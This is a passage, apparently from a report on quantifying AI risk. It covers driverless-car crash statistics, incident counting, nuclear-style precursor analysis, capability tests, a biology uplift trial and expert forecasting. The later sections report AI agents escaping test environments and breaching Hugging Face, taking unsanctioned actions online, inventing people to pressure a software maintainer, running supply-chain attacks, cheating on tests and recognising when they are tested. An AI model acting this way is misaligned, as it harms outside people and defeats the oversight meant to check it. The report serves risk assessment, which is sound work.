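| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
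| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | – |

The 64 crashes come from 372 that Waymo reported to the government. American operators of driverless cars had to report almost any contact, while human drivers often don't report a scraped bumper to anyone. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Dividing all 372 by the mileage would give 7.4 crashes per million miles and make the cars appear nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers instead of about three times safer.

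Having no fatal crashes in 50 million miles is weak evidence of a fatal crash rate below the human one. At the human rate of about 0.022 per million miles, that distance would bring 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a one-in-three chance of none. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.06 per million miles, almost three times the human rate. Data on cyclists are also sparse. The three crashes involving them are compatible with a rate well below the human one or more than three times as high, although Kusano and colleagues did find significantly fewer injury crashes involving cyclists.

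The injury figures probably make driverless cars look somewhat safer than they are, because an empty car has no passengers to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among crashes serious enough for the paper's comparison, someone was hurt in 28 percent of those with driverless cars and 66 percent of those with human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44 percent when only cars with someone inside were counted, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap.

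Insurance claims don't depend on crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on pricing insurance for driverless cars that move into new conditions, reviews a claims study covering 25.3 million miles. The study found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Waymo (2026) reports, from its own data, 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026.

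These results apply to Waymo. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Cruise, a former competitor, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger considered at least possibly reportable, but nobody can compare that number with Waymo's 64 without knowing how far Cruise's cars drove. Jang worked around the missing mileage by comparing types of crash. Across all operators, the share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on the definitions. The lower share could mean that driverless cars have fewer single-vehicle crashes or that they have more crashes with other vehicles.

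### Counting AI incidents

Nobody publishes a measure of use for language models comparable to mileage for cars. People have instead started to count what goes wrong. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used the database to count 233 incidents for 2024, 56 percent more than for 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically searches the news and includes hazards that could have led to harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the entries in the AI Incident Database by type and severity. Because the tracker and the database contain the same incidents, an increase in both is a single piece of evidence.

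An increase in recorded incidents may only mean that people use AI more or that journalists have become more interested in it. Journalists may also lose interest, which makes the increase look smaller. In an invented example, 200 incidents happen in one year and newspapers cover 100 of them. The next year, use of AI triples and so does the number of incidents, to 600, but journalists lose interest and newspapers cover only 150. The number of incidents added to the database rises by 50 percent. Dividing that number by use makes the risk appear to have halved, when it has not changed.

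Many incidents are never reported in the news. Jackson and colleagues point out that language models can fail in ways that hide the error from the user, and a fraud victim rarely learns whether the criminal used AI to write the message. These omissions make the count too low. It can also be inflated by cases where an AI system was present but did not cause the harm. Nobody knows the size of either error.

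Even for cars, dividing incidents by exposure can give a wrong rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combines entries from the AI Incident Database with 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles. The raw count rose slightly over time and the rate fell, but neither trend was statistically distinguishable from no change. The incidents came from several places, although all the miles were driven in California. The mileage also seems incomplete. It peaks at 1.05 million miles a month in August 2023, but the Waymo figures that Teoh and colleagues quote for San Francisco and Los Angeles average 1.5 million a month in 2024. Some commercial driving must be missing, which would make the rate too high.

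*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates the harm per mile from the number of miles. Driverless cars in the United States had about 9.4 incidents with injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Total incidents still nearly doubled because mileage grew 3.3-fold. The rate is more useful to someone choosing a taxi, but a city planning for emergencies needs the total.

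The fall in the rate is less certain than it looks. Total mileage for 2025 is estimated from Waymo's market share, which could be 49 or 68 percent, and the higher share would put the 2025 rate at about 7. Teoh and colleagues explain that the government also raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, so operators no longer had to report many of the smallest incidents. That change may account for part of the apparent improvement.

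### Why a new version weakens the old record

An operating record is evidence about the system that produced it. Suppose an agent has completed 10,000 runs without harm and its developer replaces it with a new version, which completes 200, also without harm. If the two versions are equally reliable, the developer can add the runs together, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03 percent. If the old runs are irrelevant, the limit is 1.5 percent, fifty times as high. The developer could instead count each old run as a tenth of a new one, which gives a limit of 0.25 percent, but that fraction is a judgement about how similar the versions are.

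Insurers' standard method for making this judgement is credibility theory. They estimate a rate as Z × (the new record) + (1 − Z) × (the wider record), where Z = n/(n + k), n is the amount of new experience and k is smaller when the groups differ more. For example, Waymo had two reportable crashes in its first 0.56 million or so driverless miles in Austin. That is 3.6 per million, slightly above the human rate of 3.48, but the sample is so small that the 95 percent interval runs from 0.4 to 13. If k is 5 million miles, the Austin record gets a tenth of the weight, and combining it with Waymo's overall rate of 1.28 gives about 1.5. If cities differ a lot and k is only half a million, the estimate is 2.5.

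An insurer can estimate k from many cities, but it is much harder to estimate how different the next language model will be, especially when it can do things that no earlier model could. An agent that lacks the skill to break out of its test environment will have a perfect record of staying inside, but this record is no evidence about whether a more skilled successor would stay inside. Changes in use matter too, because a system that was safe when it only answered questions may not be safe once a company gives it access to the company's bank account.

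### How close a near miss came

Nuclear engineers learn more from an accident-free record by studying events that could have become accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Power plants must report equipment failures and other unusual events. For each serious event, analysts take a risk model of the plant and mark whatever failed as failed. They keep the usual failure probabilities for the remaining safeguards, but raise them for any that the event weakened. The model then gives the probability that the event would have led to reactor core damage. The regulator calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

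In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Nobody was hurt and the core was undamaged. The regulator's analysts put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, which makes the incident one of the most serious accident precursors on record.

Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the operating time gives an estimated accident rate. In an invented example, a group of reactors operates for 100 reactor-years without an accident but has four precursors, with probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. They add up to 0.00121 over 100 reactor-years, or about 1.2 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. The rule of three, which uses only the absence of accidents, could show only that the rate was below 3 percent per reactor-year. The lower estimate depends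 on the model used to calculate the probabilities, though. If the model overstates how well the remaining safeguards work, it will understate the danger of every near miss, and the estimated rate will be too low.

### The Hugging Face incident as a precursor

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI discovered on July 20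 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

To treat this as a precursor, an assessor first has to define the accident. One possible definition is an event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. It comes from a paper on AI-enabled terrorism that the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The assessor then lists what else would have had to go wrong for such an accident to happen. The probabilities in this table are invented.

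| Step towards a billion-dollar loss | In July 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get out of the test environment | Happened | 1 |
| OpenAI fails to stop them before they reach another company | Happened | 1 |
| Agents start destroying data or disabling systems | Did not happen | 0.05 |
| The damage spreads to many organisations | Did not happen | 0.2 |
| The victims fail to contain it in time | Did not happen | 0.1 |

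The first two steps get a probability of 1 because those safeguards failed, however reliable OpenAI had thought them. Multiplying the rest gives 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, which is the nuclear regulator's threshold for a significant precursor. The result would be 1 in 37 if the three lower probabilities were all three times higher, and 1 in 27,000 if they were three times lower. A nuclear analyst can check the corresponding numbers against decades of data on pump and valve failures, but no such data exists for the chance that a group of agents starts destroying files. The steps are also linked, since agents good at spreading would be hard to contain.

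The incident is much stronger evidence about the first steps than about the later ones. Suppose an assessor was 90 percent confident that the yearly chance of such an escape was 1 percent, and gave the remaining 10 percent to a yearly chance of 50 percent. After seeing one escape in a year, the assessor should put about 85 percent on the higher figure. The only evidence about the later steps is one escape that did not end in disaster. Laplace's rule then gives a one-in-three chance that the next escape will end in disaster, but that figure is so high mainly because one case is very little evidence.

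More cases would improve risk estimates if assessors could tell which ones were independent. The Harvard Gazette reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. If 300 breaches each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 26 percent. But many of the breaches probably had a common cause, such as a single badly designed test. If they came from four separate containment failures, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in disaster, the chance would be about 0.4 percent.

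The breaches are also much weaker evidence about biological or chemical attacks, which would have to get past different safeguards. Casper notes that there has been no major incident of either kind, and that there is less open research on them than on hacking. He mentions an attack in India for which people consulted AI models about making poisons. A precursor analysis of that case would require estimates of the chances that the attackers could obtain materials, make a working weapon and avoid the police. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents provides almost no evidence about those chances.

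These totals mean little unless developers find their near misses and report them. In late July 2026, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. An assessor counting incidents in June would have missed these breaches. Nuclear plants must report even faults that hurt nobody, but AI developers still have much more freedom to decide which near misses to disclose, so the company that investigates its own tests most carefully may appear to have the worst record.

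## Experiments and tests on AI systems

Assessors can give an AI system a task, watch what it does and repeat the test as often as their budget allows, without waiting for incidents that companies may never disclose. Each kind of test informs a different part of a risk model. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, shows whether a system can carry out a step in the chain of events leading to harm at all. A randomised trial measures uplift, which is how much the system helps people do a task, by comparing people who have the system with people who don't. Repeated runs of an agent show how often it does something harmful that nobody asked for, which helps estimate how often accidents begin.

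### Testing what a system can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is 26 to 88 percent for Mythos Preview and 7 to 65 percent for GPT-5.5, so the results don't show which model is better at the attack.

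In the invented hospital example, a quarter of the attackers who got into the network reached the patient records. An assessor might raise that share from 0.25 to 0.6 because of the first result. The chance that an attempt succeeds would then rise from 0.02 to 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.048, and the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 4 to 9.6 a year. This test gives the assessor no reason to change the other two numbers, because AISI started each run with the attacker already inside and nobody was defending the network.

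### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

Language models outperform experts on some written tests of biology, but making a virus also takes manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models help novices with laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

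The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed them. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Taken alone, this result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

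Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 percent without language models and 40 percent with them. The tasks proved much harder, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with language models was about 1.4 times the internet-only rate, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that language models helped at all was 85.5 percent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves somewhat less trust than the planned one.

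If the pooled model is roughly right, the language models of mid-2025 may have doubled novices' chance of succeeding at a typical laboratory task or made no difference, but they did not raise it five or ten times. Some results suggest a real but modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the language-model group completed the step. Attackers with more than eight weeks might turn that partial progress into success.

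An assessor can apply the result by multiplying the chance of completing a laboratory step without AI by the uplift. If a group of novices has a 2 percent chance (an invented figure), their estimated chance with language models is 2.8 percent, with a range from 1.5 to 5.2 percent. Applying the uplift of 1.4 separately to each of three steps would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. But the pooled model's direct estimate of uplift for the three core tasks together was only 1.3, because the language models helped much more with some tasks than others. For example, they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. An assessor also cannot tell from the trial whether language models lead more people to try, since everyone in it had agreed to take part.

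The study also left out other parts of a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one project. The participants were not especially good at using the models. Two-fifths of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The age of the tested models is a bigger problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) summarises a 2025 meeting at which a participant remarked that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Hong and colleagues published faster, within six months of the last session, but OpenAI has since gone from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. An assessor estimating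 the uplift from current models could start from 1.4 but should allow for values well above 2.6.

### How often agents misbehave

In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

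Ten runs in 122 is 8.2 percent. If the true rate were 4 percent, ten or more such runs would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. If it were 15 percent, ten or fewer would occur about as rarely. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 4 to 15 percent. Splitting the runs by model gives very different rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
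| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

The overall rate depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, the rate would probably have been closer to 20 percent. The intervals are also too narrow because they assume the runs were independent, but one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

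AISI wanted to find out the most that the models could do, so it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to conclude that they could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI points out that this mistake cannot fully explain the rule-breaking, because some agents with correct instructions also broke the rules.

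The rate in everyday use is an average over everything that people ask a system to do:

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

where each w is the share of runs of one kind and each r is the rate of misbehaviour in runs of that kind. AISI measured a single r. Suppose that one everyday run in 100,000 resembled its test and that agents never misbehaved in any other. The overall rate would be about 1 in 1.2 million, and ten million runs a day would still bring about eight incidents a day. But both assumptions are invented, and AISI itself says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is outside testing.

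Comparing models under the same conditions avoids part of this problem. In September 2026, AISI published results from simulations with no connection to live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain (code that other programs rely on) in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval.

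OpenAI's own tests rank the two newer models in the opposite order from AISI's simulation. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes Astra as much less likely to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. Both sets of results could be right, because Astra may keep to its limits in more situations than Sol but go further when it exceeds them. An assessor who multiplied last year's accident rate by 4.6 (29.2 ÷ 6.3) would be assuming that AISI's simulation represents every kind of use, and OpenAI's results are good evidence that it doesn't.

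### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives only a loose upper limit on the failure rate. People send language models billions of queries a day, so even a rate far below that limit could matter. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from such a test by using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

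A language model can answer the same query differently each time. Each query therefore has some probability p of producing a harmful answer, even if a tester who asks it once sees only a refusal. Testers can estimate p by asking the query many times. If they care about one specific answer, they can calculate p directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. Jones and colleagues then convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

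ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where 1/n is the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and follow the line to larger values of n. In terms of p, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor, which is less than one.

This invented example uses two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth most dangerous query has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous has a 10⁻⁴ chance. Going from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000 therefore shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be −2.67 for the worst of 10,000 queries and −1.78, or about a 1 in 60 chance, for the worst of 100,000. Adding the smaller chances of the other queries brings the chance of at least one harmful answer among the 100,000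 to roughly one in ten. A tester who asked each of the original 1,000 queries once would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, checked the method on Claude models from 2024. They had another model write up to 100,000 queries meant to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances. From 900 queries, they forecast the highest p among 90,000 others, and 86 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close, but some were so far off that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a lognormal curve to all the queries. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because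 they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a key piece of the instructions. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

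The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Criminals who learn which wordings work and share them would violate that assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not test this case. They also extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six.

Developers can also make the test much larger. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. If a behaviour never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks, its rate in such tasks would probably be below 1 in 18,000. This approach needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it requires far more testing, and a developer with millions of customers would still have to extrapolate.

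### Threats to validity

More runs make an estimate more precise, but they don't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. A common problem is that benchmarks become too easy as models improve. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, its success rate is above 78 percent. A much stronger model would also solve it 12 times out of 12, so assessors can no longer use the range to tell whether the danger is growing. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, so Zero Energy never gave an intermediate score that assessors could convert into a probability.

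A low score can also mislead, because it may reflect the tester's budget. AISI found that an agent's measured ability changes when it is allowed to use more computing. A high score can mislead if the model cheated, since, as AISI points out, a model that exploits a flaw in the test may appear to have a skill that it lacks. AISI counts it as cheating when a model pursues its goal through an action that is out of scope or explicitly prohibited (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). All five models that AISI examined in a set of hacking tests tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Cheating is also evidence of a different risk, because an agent that breaks the rules of a test may break rules in real use.

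Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In April 2026, AISI described putting an agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment and trying to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators. AISI considers models' ability to recognise tests the main limitation of its September results. It could make the measured rate of misbehaviour too low or too high. Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and misbehaves in a tenth of the others. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, the measured rate is 5 percent and the real rate is 10 percent. But if it breaks rules more freely when it concludes that nothing is real, the measured rate will be too high. AISI's investigation of the July runs had not established whether the agents thought the real people they contacted were part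 of an exercise.

Tests are artificial even when the model doesn't notice it is being tested. In biology, written benchmarks leave out manual work, which is probably one reason why models that scored as well as experts helped novices so little. Hacking tests are more realistic because the simulated machines run real software, but Zero Energy still lacked many of the defences a company would have. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the network had automatic protection against malicious software but no security team to respond to an attack, and that AISI had switched off one of Windows' defences for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended. If a real security team stopped nine attacks in ten, a success rate near 100 percent in the test would fall to about 10 percent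 in practice.

Other differences make the test harder than reality. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also cautions that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But an attacker can try many companies. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, 1,000 attempts would cost about $168,000 and, if one in a hundred succeeded, would result in ten break-ins.

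## Structured expert judgement

A cyber range can't measure how many criminals would pay for those thousand attempts. A risk model needs that number as an input, along with how often each group would attack and how much damage a successful attack would cause. Murray and colleagues point out that no objective data link a hacking benchmark score to any of these quantities. Some experiments are also impossible. To measure how much AI helps a government's spies, for example, a researcher would have to recruit some and let them attack real targets.

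Nearly every AI risk model contains numbers that experts estimated. Jackson and colleagues think modellers use these estimates partly to make up for the weakness of current tests, and warn that this can shift the uncertainty onto subjective judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect and combine such judgements, and nuclear engineers have used it for decades.

### How to ask

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert answers the questions alone and anonymously. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity stops people from deferring to the most senior member of the group. But when the answers move closer together, the facilitator can't always tell whether the experts have learned something or given in to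 the majority.

Murray and colleagues used a modified version called the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts first study the question and give private estimates with their reasons. They then discuss their differences with a facilitator, without having to agree, and privately estimate again. Finally, the organisers combine the second set of estimates. Each estimate has four parts:

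1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best guess
4. the expert's confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

People asked for a range that is 90 percent certain to contain the truth usually give one that is too narrow. Letting them choose a range and then say how confident they are in it reduces this error. Suppose an expert's best guess is that an attack has a 2 percent chance of success, and the expert is 70 percent confident in a range of 0.5 to 8 percent. To compare this range with other experts' ranges, an analyst can widen it to 90 percent confidence by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70, which gives 0.07 to 9.7 percent.

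Murray and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each expert's answers, with its peak at the best guess. For counts and sums of money, the mean of the curve is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are its lowest and highest values and m is the best guess. If an expert's curve for the number of criminal groups runs from 10 to 90 and peaks at 20, the mean is 30. Using the best guess alone would therefore understate the risk by a third.

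Structured expert judgement is slow. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts studied one ransomware model with ten inputs and estimated each input at five levels of AI ability, which meant up to 50 four-part answers per round. One expert gave a number three times lower than the figure for attacks without AI, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer at all five levels. The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should probably give a wide range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another.

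### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to test experts before relying on them. The analyst mixes the real questions with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, then over 20 seed questions, on average, one true answer will fall below the low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above the high value.

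Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get counts at least as far from this pattern. His information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and an expert with very poor calibration gets no weight at all. In this example, the counts and information scores are invented:

| Expert | Below low value | Low to median | Median to high | Above high value | Calibration | Information | Weight |
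|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 89% |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.00001 | 2.0 | 0% |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 11% |

Expert B sounded the most precise, but 11 of the 20 true answers fell outside B's ranges. Expert C's ranges contained all 20 but were too wide to be of much use. A simple average would have given B and C a third of the weight each.

The method depends on seed questions that resemble the real ones. Someone with a good sense of last year's ransom payments may have no idea what criminals would do with an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Murray and colleagues gave all nine experts equal weight.

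### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1 percent and another at 20 percent. The average of the probabilities is 10.5 percent. An analyst could instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 99 and 1 to 4. Multiplying 1/99 by 1/4 gives 1/396, which has a square root of about 1/19.9. Odds of 1 to 19.9 are a probability of 4.8 percent.

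If the first expert then lowers their estimate from 1 percent to one in a million, the average of the probabilities hardly changes, falling to 10 percent, but the average of the odds falls to 0.05 percent. One very confident optimist can therefore cancel out the other expert's concern when odds are averaged, while one pessimist can dominate an average of probabilities.

Averaging odds handles new evidence more consistently than averaging probabilities. If both experts learn something that doubles their odds, the averaged odds double too, whether the analyst averages before or after the news. With probabilities, if the experts start at 1 and 20 percent, averaging before the update gives 19 percent and averaging after it gives 17.7 percent. The average probability is still better for making a decision when the analyst can't tell which expert is right.

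Neither average works well when experts hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose three experts all start at 1 percent and each finds independent evidence that triples the odds. Each will then say about 3 percent, and either average will be about 3 percent. Someone who knew all three pieces would multiply the odds by 27 and get 21 percent. This is a good reason to let experts share their evidence before they give their final estimates.

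When a model has several inputs, averaging each input across experts before running the model can also distort the result. Suppose one expert expects 10 criminal groups with a 1 percent chance of success each, and another expects 100 groups with a 10 percent chance. Their models predict 0.1 and 10 successes, which average 5.05. Averaging the inputs first gives 55 groups and a 5.5 percent chance, or about 3 successes, because it loses the information that the same expert gave the higher estimate for both. Murray and colleagues avoid this by picking an expert at random for each run of their simulation and drawing every input from that person's answers.

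### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good results in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. They forecast and debated in four stages, and earned rewards both for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

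The median domain expert estimated about a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster estimated about 0.4 percent. Months of debate did little to narrow the difference.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

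| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four probably occurred because language models improved faster than people expected, so together they are little more evidence than a single result and favour the experts by perhaps 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the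 air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's forecast, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

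### Forecasting an epidemic

In July 2025, the same institute and its co-authors published the largest study so far of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI could do. These are the experts' medians:

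| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard was to keep the leading models' weights secret and protect the models against users who try to get around their restrictions. The other was to legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts judged that the two safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but nobody has measured that effect.

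Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Someone who accepted the first two figures in the table should then have raised their estimate from 0.3 to 1.5 percent.

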